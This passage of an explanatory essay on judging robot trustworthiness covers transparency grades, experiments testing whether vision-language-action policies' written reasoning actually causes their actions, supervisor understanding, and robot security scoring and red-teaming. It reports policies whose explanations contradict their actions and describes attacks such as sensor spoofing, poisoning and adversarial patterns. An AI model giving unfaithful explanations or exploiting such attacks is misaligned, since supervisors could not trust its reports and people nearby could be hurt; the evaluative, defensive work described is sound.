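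The five grades should stay separate. An average would hide a zero for bystanders behind a high grade for investigators, and the levels only rank transparency, so level 4 is not twice as transparent as level 2. Winfield and colleagues also warn against saying only that a system complies with the standard, since reaching level 1 for a single group is enough to comply. They recommend choosing the levels after an ethical risk assessment. The highest level isn't always best, because disclosure can expose private data or help an attacker.

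Checking that a feature is present does not show that it works well. A "why" button that always displayed "avoiding an obstacle" would violate the draft's honesty requirement, but an assessor who pressed it once, next to an obstacle, would not notice. The working group also debated whether a robot should supply a plain log or an explanation. An explanation is easier to use, but it is the system's interpretation of events and may add errors or bias.

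A robot can also get a high transparency grade and still make bad decisions. If it drove through a crowd of visitors because that was the shortest route, a complete log would record the decision accurately and help an engineer prevent similar ones. The hospital would still need the performance tests to learn how often the robot makes such decisions.

### Testing whether the stated reason caused the action

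When engineers program a decision unit by hand, they can make it log the rule that triggered each action, and the "why" button can display that rule. A learned policy has no list of rules. Some recent policies instead generate a short text, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text describes the scene and gives a reason for the next movement.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. A higher success rate is evidence only that the reasoning is functional. To test faithfulness, researchers change the supposed reason and see whether the action changes with it.

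Testers could vary whether the lift is full to see if crowding makes the hospital robot wait. Suppose the robot waits in 38 of 40 trials with a full lift (95%) and 36 of 40 with an empty one (90%). Crowding is then probably not the main cause, and a badly adjusted door sensor might be. Testers should also read the robot's message in the empty trials, because "lift full" would be a false explanation there.

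With a policy that writes out its reasons, testers can also leave the scene alone and change the text. Write $o$ for what the robot observes, $z$ for its stated reason and $a$ for its action. Foutter and colleagues give a strict definition for reasoning in several steps. For a single step, it says that for any substitute reason $z'$,

$$p(a \mid do(z = z'), o) = p(a \mid z').$$

The $do$ means that the testers set the reason themselves. In words, once the reason is fixed, the robot's observations no longer affect the action. If testers replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would turn right whatever its cameras showed.

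Few people would want a robot that met this definition perfectly. A delivery robot that hit a bed because its text wrongly described the corridor as clear would count as completely faithful. It seems more sensible to require that the text strongly influence the action, and that a separate safety system be able to stop the robot when the text is wrong.

### Two experiments that changed the text

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes its reasoning before each short series of movements. It controlled a simulated arm in ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the policy could identify the task only from language. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or neither, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. They ran 600 attempts under each condition.

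| Instruction | Reasoning before the action | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Policy's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Inserting correct reasoning raised the success rate under a wrong instruction by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval about 32 to 64), and all ten tasks improved. The reasoning must therefore have influenced the movements, because inserting it would have made no difference if it had only repeated what the camera already showed.

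It was not the only influence, though. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted 5 to 15. The wrong instruction probably explains much of the shortfall, but the conflict between the two texts, or the way the researchers inserted the reasoning, may also have contributed. Wrong names in the reasoning mattered less when the policy depended less on language. In earlier runs, wrong names lowered success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on LIBERO's three other sets.

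Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that changing a driving model's stated decision barely changed its scores. They trained the model to write its reasoning and then plan a car's path for the next three seconds. When they replaced the driving decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, its score for matching recorded human driving fell from 92.56 to 92.39, and its score when a simulated car followed the plans fell from 92.38 to 92.17.

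Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene also had little effect. The model planned mainly from written figures for the car's speed, recent positions and route. A version trained without those figures scored 54.56 and 79.19, while a version trained with the figures but not images or reasoning scored 92.92 and 92.54, slightly better than the full model.

Song and colleagues then flipped the sideways part of the car's recent path in the written figures, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. The model reversed its planned turn, but in every output they inspected from one version of the model, the text still gave correct reasons for the original turn. A person reading that text would have expected the car to turn in the opposite direction from the one it planned.

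Their scores are averages over many scenes, so the text could have mattered in a few without noticeably changing the result. A car travelling steadily can often plan three seconds ahead from its speed alone, and reasoning might have more influence in an emergency. But a supervisor also most needs a faithful explanation in an emergency, and good average scores don't show that the car would give one.

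The results of the two experiments are compatible because the tasks differed. In the robot-arm tasks, only language identified the goal, while in the driving scenes, the written figures were nearly enough to plan the path. Results also depend on the policy. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another policy, GraspVLA, received reasoning for one task and an instruction for a different one. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. A manufacturer therefore needs to test its own policy on its own tasks, because a good result for another robot is weak evidence about its own.

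A less demanding test is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes forcing a policy to act after only some of its reasoning steps, then measuring the distance between that action and the one it chose after all of them. A large distance suggests that the missing steps mattered. The distance was notably small with no reasoning at all, so the policy was already close to its final action at the start. This test also needs care, because unfinished reasoning is an unusual input and might affect the policy for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

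### Explanations that fit the action

Foutter and colleagues changed what the robot saw rather than the text, using an image generator to add hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes. Another AI model judged whether each policy's text and planned path were appropriate responses to the hazard. Across four policies, both were appropriate and the path followed from the stated reason in only 4.5% to 7.6% of scenes. With a cyclist in the road, one policy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

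The best policy, which the team had trained to keep its reasoning consistent, passed in five scenes. The others passed in about three each, so its lead could easily be due to chance. Its planned path responded properly in 21 scenes but its text in only 12, so the explanation was wrong in at least nine scenes where the path was right. None of the policies had trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication rather than a measure of driving ability. Even so, the scores are very low for explanations that a supervisor might have to rely on in an emergency.

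Consistency is easier to check than faithfulness because testers only have to compare the scene, the text and the action. On about 20,000 ordinary driving scenes, a policy trained for consistency produced fully consistent outputs 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a policy trained only to plan accurate paths. The gain in consistency looks worth the loss of accuracy in the planned paths, which was about 4%, but the explanations still failed at least one check in nearly four scenes out of ten.

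An inconsistent explanation is incomplete at best, but a consistent one may still be unfaithful. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a policy could choose its action in some other way and write a text that happens to fit. The hospital robot's "lift full" would be consistent whenever the lift was full, even if the robot was waiting because of its door sensor. Only a test that changed whether the lift was full, or changed the text, could expose this.

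A written plan can also be right while the movements go wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a policy whose plans were always correct on one set of familiar tasks, and found that most of its failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. They had the policy propose up to ten movement sequences at each step, simulated the outcomes, and used a vision-language model to find one that matched the plan. This method raised success to 45% in tests with a changed background and camera angle, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

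This check would make a robot's written plan a better guide to what it will do next. The plan also helps cause the action, because the robot carries out movements that match it. However, Wu and colleagues predicted the outcomes with the same simulator in which they ran the tasks. A real robot would have to use a digital twin or a learned model of its surroundings, which would make more mistakes. The check also cannot help if none of the proposed movements is good.

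### Whether the supervisor understands

Even a faithful explanation is useless if the supervisor does not take it in. Chen and colleagues' 2014 model of agent transparency, which Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises, sorts the information a display can offer into three levels. The model is based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the hospital robot, the levels could look like this:

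1. Current state and goal: "At the second-floor lift, taking blood samples to ward 6."
2. Reasoning: "Waiting because the lift is full. The other lift is out of order."
3. Projection, with its uncertainty: "Likely to board within two minutes. 70% chance of arriving on time."

The supervisor can use the current state to decide where to send a porter, the reasoning to judge whether a porter could help, and the projection to decide whether to send one now. The projection is useful only if the percentage is well calibrated. If the robot again displayed 90% before crowded trips that succeed 71% of the time, she would wait too often.

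These levels describe the display, so testers still have to find out what the supervisor has understood. One method is to pause a simulated shift without warning, blank the screen and ask where the robot is, why it has stopped and what it will do when the lift opens. Testers can check the first answer against the simulator's record and the last by resuming the simulation. They should score the questions separately, because a supervisor who always knows where the robot is may not know what it will do next.

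Suppose a person correctly answers 18 of 20 questions about the robot's position but only 9 of 20 about its next action, and each question has three choices. The 45% score on the next action has a 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 66%. This includes the 33% expected from guessing, so the test does not show that the person can predict the robot's next action better than by guessing.

Questions about the robot's reasons are harder to score. If testers mark an answer correct because it matches the message on the screen, they are testing whether the user read the message. A user could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to predict the robot's behaviour if its messages do not reflect its actual reasons. Asking users to predict what the robot will do in situations they have not seen before is a better test of understanding, because it exposes false explanations as well as confusing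 ones.

Pausing interrupts the work, and a supervisor who expects questions about the lift may start watching it more closely than usual. Testers can instead ask a question while the shift continues and time the answer. A slow answer may mean that the supervisor had to search the display for it or that she was busy with something else.

People may also struggle to judge an explanation even when they can read it easily. Foutter and colleagues asked four people to check 100 driving explanations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average agreement was 0.69 on whether the chosen manoeuvre followed from the stated justification, but only 0.48 on whether the description matched the scene. A supervisor watching a moving robot would probably find it at least as hard to compare a description with the scene.

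### Whether more information leads to better decisions

Hospitals want transparency mainly so that supervisors will step in when they should, and only then. To test whether it has this effect, experimenters can give the same supervisors different displays in random order, include cases in which the robot is wrong, and record the supervisors' decisions, response times and workload. An overall accuracy figure can hide a display's most important effect, which is on how well supervisors judge when to step in.

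Suppose a supervisor judges 100 of the robot's choices, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| Display | Good choices she allows | Bad choices she stops | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% |
| State and reasons | 79 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 84% |

Her accuracy is the same with both displays, but with reasons on the screen she lets 15 bad choices through instead of 12. Convincing explanations have made her more willing to accept the robot's choices, good or bad. These figures are invented, but Winfield and colleagues list this danger among the standard's challenges. They cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and warn that this may add to the tendency to assume that automated systems are right. Experimenters should therefore include plenty of cases in which the robot gives a plausible reason for a bad choice.

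Response time also needs to be interpreted alongside accuracy. If the robot moves at one metre per second, it travels three metres further while a supervisor spends three extra seconds reading a reason for its choice. The delay could be worthwhile if she is deciding whether to reroute the robot, but not if it is about to hit someone. A faster response isn't necessarily better, since she may have stopped reading the reasons.

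A supervisor's workload depends on how many robots she supervises. Suppose each robot displays a new reason once a minute and she needs four seconds to read it. One robot takes up four seconds of every minute, but 20 robots would need 80 seconds, more than she has. A test with one robot on a quiet ward would therefore miss the problem. To measure workload, experimenters can ask her to rate it afterwards, or give her a second task, such as answering the telephone, and see how much her performance on that task drops.

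Kalluri, reviewing earlier research, writes that greater transparency generally helps people match their trust to what a system can do, but that too much information can burden them. Kalluri does not quantify either effect, and both probably depend on the display, the task and the person. People also tend to give more transparent systems higher trust ratings, but a higher rating does not show that the supervisor makes better decisions.

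The position paper *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also warns that too much transparency can overwhelm people, and that explanations from language models can be wordy, convincing and wrong, though it doesn't measure these risks. It suggests giving everyday users simpler explanations than developers get, and letting a robot's movements convey some of the information. Roboticists call a movement legible if it helps an observer work out the robot's goal. If the hospital robot turned towards the lift well before reaching it, visitors could see where it was going without reading anything.

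The overload objection is therefore mainly an argument against showing everything to everyone at once. The robot can log its reasons for investigators while the supervisor's screen shows only the robot's state and any expected delay, with a button to display the reason. Checking the reason takes her a few seconds, and the arrangement works only if she notices something odd enough to check. If the robot is taking the wrong drawer to ward 6 with high confidence, the shorter display may give her no cause to press the button.

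## Security vulnerability: what an attacker could make the robot do

The supervisor can't rely on the screen if an attacker has changed what it shows. An attacker who controlled the hospital robot could send it to the wrong ward while the screen showed the right destination and a sensible reason. Nahavandi's third group of factors covers the weaknesses that would allow this.

Roboticists often distinguish safety (protection against accidents and malfunctions) from security (protection against people who mean harm). Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, use this distinction but argue that a robot's safety depends on its security. An attacker who takes over a robot can steal or destroy files, as they could on an office computer, and can also use the robot to hit someone.

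### Where an attacker can get in

Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, sort attacks by whether they target a robot's perception, its planning or its control, which roughly match Nahavandi's three units. DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, add the hardware and the companies that supply the parts. For the hospital robot, the main places to attack might be these:

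| Place | What an attacker might do | What the robot might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and positioning signals | Send false signals or put up a misleading marker | Stop at the wrong door or drive towards a staircase |
| Network and middleware (software that passes messages between the robot's parts) | Send commands that look like the supervisor's | Speed up, or unlock the drawer for a stranger |
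| Other software | Exploit a programming error to run their own code | Drive with its safety limits switched off |
| Hardware | Alter a chip, or use an exposed port | Brake late, or leak patients' data |
| Suppliers | Hide malicious code in an update | Stop in a corridor, along with every other robot in the fleet |
| Learned policy | Corrupt the training data, or show the camera a misleading pattern | Treat a person as open floor |

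In a spoofing attack, the attacker feeds a sensor false information and may never touch the robot's software. Neupane and colleagues describe a 2020 demonstration in which researchers slightly altered a speed limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. The camera was working normally, so a check for faulty equipment would have found nothing.

False positioning signals can be harder to notice than missing ones. If the hospital robot's reported position jumped five metres, its software could reject the reading. But an attacker who shifted the reported position a centimetre at a time might move it just as far without producing a suspicious reading. To guard against this, the robot can check the signal against its wheel sensors and laser scanner. Testers can measure how well this works by recording how far false signals pull the robot off its path before it detects the mismatch.

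An attacker can use a network to reach many robots from far away. In 2015, hackers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car did not check that new software came from the manufacturer, so an attacker could reprogram a chip that sent instructions to the steering and brakes.

Buyers have little chance of finding weaknesses hidden in the hardware. DiLuoffo and Michalson take apart a motion sensor board that costs about $35 and find several complex chips from different sources. A buyer can confirm that the board measures motion, but not that it does nothing else. DiLuoffo and Michalson also cite researchers who added hidden circuits to a chip design without being detected by standard power tests. Attackers have used software suppliers similarly, such as by putting malicious code into CCleaner, a common computer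 program. Installing every update promptly would normally make a hospital safer, but it would also expose the hospital sooner to a malicious update.

### Scoring a single flaw

Security analysts usually rate a known flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives it a severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the system. In version 3.1, the base score combines exploitability, which reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw, and impact, which reflects what they gain.

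NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, gives the formula for exploitability as

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI.$$

The four factors are the attack vector (where the attacker has to be), the attack complexity, the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it, the impact is

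$$I = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1 - C)(1 - G)(1 - A)\right],$$

where $C$, $G$ and $A$ measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information secret, integrity means keeping data and commands unaltered, and availability means keeping the system working. Each is worth 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The base score is $E + I$, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. It is 0 if there is no impact.

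Suppose anyone on the internet could take full control of the hospital robot without a password or anyone's help. The attack vector is worth 0.85, low complexity 0.77, no privileges 0.85 and no user action 0.85, so

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89,$$

$$I = 6.42 \times (1 - 0.44^3) \approx 5.87.$$

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. DiLuoffo and Michalson report the same score for a real flaw in software from the robot maker ROBOTIS. The flaw let an oversized message overflow the memory set aside for it.

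If the attacker instead had to be within radio range of the hospital robot, the attack vector would score 0.62. Exploitability would fall to 2.84 and the total to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. The flaw would then count as high (7.0 to 8.9) instead of critical (9.0 or more). The difference might matter little to a hospital, because hundreds of strangers come within radio range of the robot every day.

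*Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A score of 9.8 therefore does not mean that an attack is likely. The base score does not account for how many people want to attack the robot or the obstacles they face. A critical flaw in a robot with its network switched off may be less urgent than a medium-severity flaw in a robot that strangers can touch.

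### Why the score misses bodily harm

Suppose the hospital robot has two flaws that anyone on the internet can exploit. One lets an attacker watch the camera video, and the other lets them raise the robot's speed limit. The first causes a high loss of confidentiality and the second a high loss of integrity. Only the second could physically injure a patient, but both flaws score 7.5 because the two losses have the same weight.

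CVSS also gives little weight to attacks that require touching the machine. A physical attack vector has a weight of only 0.2, so a flaw that gave full control to anyone who used an exposed port would score 6.8, or medium. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues explain that these weights suit software on guarded servers. But many robots work in public, where anyone can walk up to them.

One of their examples is a device that plugs into a car and connects it to the driver's phone, with "password" as its default password. A nearby attacker could use the device to steal data or make the car crash. The flaw scores 7.6 under CVSS 3.0, or 8.8 if the analyst marks it as affecting systems beyond the device itself. That adjustment adds the same 1.2 points whether the other system is the car's brakes or its radio, if the analyst enters the same losses for both.

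The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports criticism that version 3.1 did not adequately represent human safety or industrial control systems. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) now has analysts rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from that on "subsequent systems", which can include human safety. Analysts also record whether an attack depends on special conditions, such as winning a race between two processes, and whether a user has to take part knowingly.

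Version 4.0 also has a safety label. *Safety*, from the security coordination centre CERT/CC, defines it by the injury categories of an international safety standard. The label is "negligible" for the lowest category and "present" for the three higher ones, up to catastrophic. It belongs to a supplemental group that never changes the score, so a buyer who sorts flaws by score alone will miss it. A hospital can make its own rule, such as fixing every flaw marked "present" before the robot is used again. This seems sensible, although the label cannot distinguish a flaw that could seriously injure one person from one that could kill several.

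### A scoring system for robots

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues, who worked for two security firms, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to deal with these problems. They kept the structure of CVSS 3.0 and changed three main things. Touching a robot in a public place now counts as much as being within radio range. An age factor, $Y$, raises the exploitability of flaws that have been known for longer, on the grounds that the manufacturer should have fixed them. A safety term, $H$, adds to the impact:

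$$I = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1 - C)(1 - G)(1 - A) + 1.2H\right].$$

$H$ is 0.35 if the flaw could hurt people, 0.15 if it could damage only the surroundings, and 0 if it could do neither. For newly reported flaws in the hospital robot, the two systems would give these scores:

| Invented flaw | CVSS 3.1 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can watch the video | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Anyone on the internet can raise the speed limit | 7.5 | 10.0 |
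| Anyone who uses an exposed port has full control | 6.8 | 10.0 |

The safety term improves the scoring by separating the dangerous flaw from the leak. But RVSS scores quickly reach the maximum of 10, so the system cannot rank the most serious flaws against each other. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues applied it to disclosed flaws in commercial robots. The score for a flaw in VGo, a slow telepresence robot with a screen and camera, rose from 8.8 to 10, even though they say the robot poses little danger. They also gave a 10 to a flaw in Universal Robots' industrial arms that could let an attacker take over the controller and disable the safety mechanisms entirely.

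RVSS can also produce a lower score than CVSS. Software on some Robotis robots accepted movement commands without checking who had sent them. This flaw scored 9.1 under CVSS but 7.7 under RVSS, because an attacker would typically need to be near the robot and have physical access to it, and because most of the robots were toys or teaching aids. The lower score seems reasonable for a toy in a locked classroom, but less so for a heavier machine running the same software. Analysts should therefore score each robot in the place where it is used, rather than copy a score from one product to another.

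The safety term also gives odd results when a flaw causes no other kind of loss. In an example based on ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues assume a possible danger to people but no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flaw scores 0 under CVSS and 5.9 under RVSS, which is still only a medium rating even though the flaw could injure someone. They acknowledge that an analyst might also count a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 7.3.

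The weights have no clear empirical basis. The article gives three different age weights (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) for a flaw reported between one and three years ago. An age weight is also a poor measure of slow repairs, because it raises the score of an old flaw whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. A hospital would learn more from a separate record of which flaws remain open and for how long.

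### From single flaws to attack paths

An attacker may combine several minor flaws to do something that none of them would allow alone. Analysts study this with attack graphs, which show what an attacker needs for each step and what each step makes possible.

Suppose a maintenance tablet for the hospital robot uses the visitors' wireless network and stores the robot's password. An attacker could take over the tablet, find the password and send the robot commands. If there were a 30% chance that someone would take over the tablet this year and a 50% chance that they would then find and use the password, the path would have a 15% chance of success. If the robot's exposed port gave a second, independent path with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

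$$1 - (1 - 0.15)(1 - 0.10) = 23.5\%.$$

Removing the stored password would close the first path and reduce the total to 10%, even if the tablet's flaw remained. A hospital can therefore use an attack graph to help decide what to fix first, which it cannot do with a list of CVSS scores alone.

DiLuoffo and Michalson describe a tool called CRISM (Cyber Risk Scoring and Mitigation), which automates much of this work:

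1. Network scans and internal tests show which machines can reach one another, and the tool builds an attack graph from them.
2. The tool looks up known flaws in those machines in the National Vulnerability Database and takes their CVSS impact scores.
3. It estimates a risk probability from each flaw's stage of life, such as whether a patch exists and whether anyone has applied it.
4. It combines the probability with the impact score and sorts the attack paths by impact, cost and difficulty.

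CRISM can only include flaws that someone has found and recorded, and DiLuoffo and Michalson point out that the ways of attacking autonomous robots are not yet fully known. The graph for a new robot may therefore be empty even if the robot is vulnerable. Attacks on sensors are a particular problem because a network scan does not detect things like a misleading sign in a corridor.

The probabilities are also doubtful. Some researchers convert CVSS scores into probabilities of attack, although the scores were never meant to measure likelihood. DiLuoffo and Michalson add that many methods ignore how flaws depend on one another, and that one of the methods they review leaves out what the attacker already knows. If the hospital used the same password for the tablet, the robot and the lift, an attacker who learned it once could take all three, and multiplying separate probabilities would make that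 look very unlikely. (Bayesian networks can represent such links, and researchers also use them to combine security with other factors.)

Large graphs are hard to analyse. If ten machines could all reach one another, and both the attacker and the robot could connect to any of them, there would be nearly 9.9 million routes to the robot that used no machine twice. Analysts can still look for a few connections that many routes share. The hospital, for example, might put the robots on a separate network and check everything allowed into it.

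### What a Common Criteria level certifies

A buyer may prefer an independent certificate to the manufacturer's own analysis. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. The manufacturer defines the target of evaluation, which is the product or part to be assessed, and lists its security claims. An accredited laboratory then tests whether the claims hold and assigns an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At EAL1, the laboratory tests how the product functions. EAL4 requires methodical design, testing and review, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design, with mathematical proof that it has the stated properties.

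The evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how rigorous the evaluation was, so it does not rank products by how hard they are to attack. A product with a few modest claims could reach a higher level than one with ambitious claims. DiLuoffo and Michalson cite 2006 estimates that certification costs $175,000 to $750,000 and takes 7 to 24 months for EAL4, and costs up to $2 million and takes up to 48 months for EAL5.

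The target of evaluation can be a small part of the product. Green Hills' INTEGRITY, the core of an operating system, reached a level above EAL6, but the evaluation did not cover application software or services such as device drivers. A manufacturer could put that core in the hospital robot and truthfully advertise the certificate, even though nobody had evaluated the software that unlocks the drawer. Buyers should therefore check the target of evaluation before the level.

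Certificates can also go out of date quickly, because the laboratory evaluates one version and new attacks may appear the following week. DiLuoffo and Michalson want evaluations of robots to cover sensors, actuators and AI components as well as conventional software. That would make the certificate more relevant, but the evaluation would take even longer. A manufacturer that retrained its policy every month could never finish an EAL4 evaluation before the policy changed.

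A narrower U.S. standard, FIPS 140-3, may be useful for robots in public places. It covers the modules that encrypt data and store secret keys. At level 2, a module must show evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal. At level 3, it should have a high probability of detecting physical intrusion and responding to it, and level 4 requires complete protection around the module. Such protection would make it harder to steal a key by opening the hospital robot's cabinet, but it would not stop an attacker from misleading the camera.

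### Measuring attacks on a learned policy

Attacks on learned policies need different tests, because a policy can be vulnerable without containing a programming error. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, while an evasion attack alters the input to the trained system. DiLuoffo and Michalson give the example of a classifier that classified a stop sign with slightly altered text as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

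One measurement asks how far an image has to change before a classifier changes its answer. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for a wrong one. The answer switches to the wrong label when $g$ falls to 0. If $g$ can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image, then an attacker's change $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

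For example, if the correct label leads by 0.6 and $L$ is 3, no change to the image smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. A method called CLEVER estimates $L$ by sampling points near the original image. If the sample misses the steepest change, the calculated limit is too high. Another method, CNN-Cert, calculates a guaranteed limit.

DiLuoffo and Michalson note that the researchers tested both methods only on image data. The result also depends on how the researchers measure changes to an image. A sticker alters a small part of an image by a large amount, so it may far exceed a limit calculated for slight changes spread over the whole image. An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit, since visitors may not notice a strange poster on a hospital wall.

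Testers can measure an attack's effect on the whole robot with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves a stated aim. This rate depends on the aim, since making the robot fail is usually easier than making it do one particular thing. It also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the policy's internal workings, while in a black-box test they can only observe how it responds to different inputs.

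Suppose testers put misleading patterns in a corridor and the hospital robot turns into the wrong ward in 20 of 50 trips. The attack success rate is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. The testers also need to run the same trips without the patterns. If the robot still turned into the wrong ward in 15 of those 50 trips, most of the errors would be due to a problem with its navigation rather than to the patterns.

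An average success rate across different attacks can hide attacks that work reliably. If the testers tried ten patterns five times each, the 20 successes might come from four patterns that worked every time and six that never worked. A real attacker could try them all and keep one that worked. Testers should report the most successful attack and then repeat it in fresh trials, because luck tends to inflate the best of ten results. They should also state how many tries an attacker gets. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts.

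Engineers can train a policy on misleading images to make it harder to fool, but DiLuoffo and Michalson cite studies in which such training made models less accurate overall. They also report that defences against one attack tend not to work against new ones. After adding a defence, the hospital should therefore measure the robot's performance on ordinary deliveries again and let the testers design new attacks against the defended robot, as a real attacker would.

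### Why a clean record proves little

The 3/T rule for reliability can't reliably bound the rate of attacks, because it assumes that future days will resemble those already observed, and attackers can choose when to attack. If the hospital robot ran for 1,000 days without an attack, the rule would put the attack rate below 0.003 a day. But attackers might wait until the manufacturer has sold robots to 500 hospitals, because a single flaw would then be worth much more. Accidental disturbances, such as dust on a camera, don't become more common because a hospital depends on the robot.

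The rate can also change suddenly. If someone publishes a method for opening the drawer, a robot that was too much trouble to attack may become an easy target, even though the robot itself hasn't changed. This makes it very hard to give security a probability comparable to a mechanical failure rate.

DiLuoffo and Michalson try to account for the attacker by multiplying each security level by the attacker's likely reward, the likely damage and the likelihood of an attack. These factors do matter, but higher scores mean more trust, so their formula, taken literally, rates a robot as more trustworthy when an attack is more likely. They also give no reliable way to find the likelihood of an attack, which the formula needs as an input.

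Counting a robot's known flaws does not reliably measure how vulnerable it is. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the main public catalogue of flaws held very few entries for robots, and they suggested that manufacturers did not want to reveal weaknesses publicly. A manufacturer that invites researchers to attack its robots may publish 12 flaws in a year, while a competitor that threatens to sue them publishes none. A buyer who compared these counts would choose the competitor's robot, which is probably less secure.

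Two teams searching independently can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 8 flaws are 40% of about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger. It also covers only the kinds of flaw that the teams knew how to look for.

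### What testers can measure instead

A hospital can measure how well prepared it is for attacks without predicting them. It can measure how much work an attack takes, how quickly the manufacturer repairs a flaw, and how much harm an attacker could do.

To measure how much work an attack takes, a hospital can hire a red team to attack the robot as a real adversary might. Suppose the team unlocks the drawer after 40 hours. The manufacturer fixes the flaw, and a new team still can't unlock the drawer after 300 hours. This is good evidence that the robot has become harder to attack, provided the second team was as skilled and had the same access. However, an adversary with better tools or help from an employee might need much less than 300 hours.

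Repair time should run from the first report of a flaw until the last robot has the fix. If the manufacturer releases a patch after 5 days but one robot sits offline in a storeroom for another 60, that robot remains open to attack for 65 days. A fleet average would hide this delay. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say that robot makers often leave flaws unpatched and suggest minor precautions to users instead, so a buyer should ask for past repair times before signing a contract.

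Limits on damage are perhaps the most useful of these measurements, because they can hold no matter how the attacker got in. If the hospital robot weighs 100 kilograms and moves at 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is 50 joules. An attacker who doubled its speed would raise this to 200 joules. An attacker who controlled the main software could remove a speed limit set there, but a separate limiter on the motors could keep working. The attacker could block the supervisor's stop signal if it travels over a compromised network, so the robot also needs a button on its body that cuts power directly.

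Testers can check these limits by giving the red team full control of the main computer and recording the worst things the team can make the robot do. They should test the drawer and the data as well as the wheels, because a robot that cannot run anyone over could still give a patient's medicine to a stranger. They should also try to reprogram the limiter from the main computer. If they succeed, an attacker could too, and the 50-joule limit would no longer hold.

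## Combining the factors into one judgement

Once the hospital has a success rate for each kind of corridor, an upper limit on failures per hour, five transparency grades and a red team's report, it must still decide whether to put the robot to work. Nahavandi's list has no formula or weights for combining these measurements into one judgement.

Engineers can combine the factors by adding weighted scores, setting a minimum for each factor, assigning an overall level, or linking the factors in a Bayesian network, a type of probability model. These methods can produce different judgements of the same robot because they differ in whether strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another.

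In a hypothetical example, a hospital choosing between two delivery robots scores each from 0 to 1 on performance, transparency and security. Performance is the robot's success rate at visiting time. Transparency is the share of questions about the robot's next action that supervisors answer correctly. Security is the share of ten attack goals that a red team failed to reach. The team reached eight of the ten against robot A, so robot A scores 0.2 for security.

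| | Performance | Transparency | Security | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.695 |
| Robot B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

### Weighted sums

Each total is a weighted sum. With scores $x_i$ and weights $w_i$,

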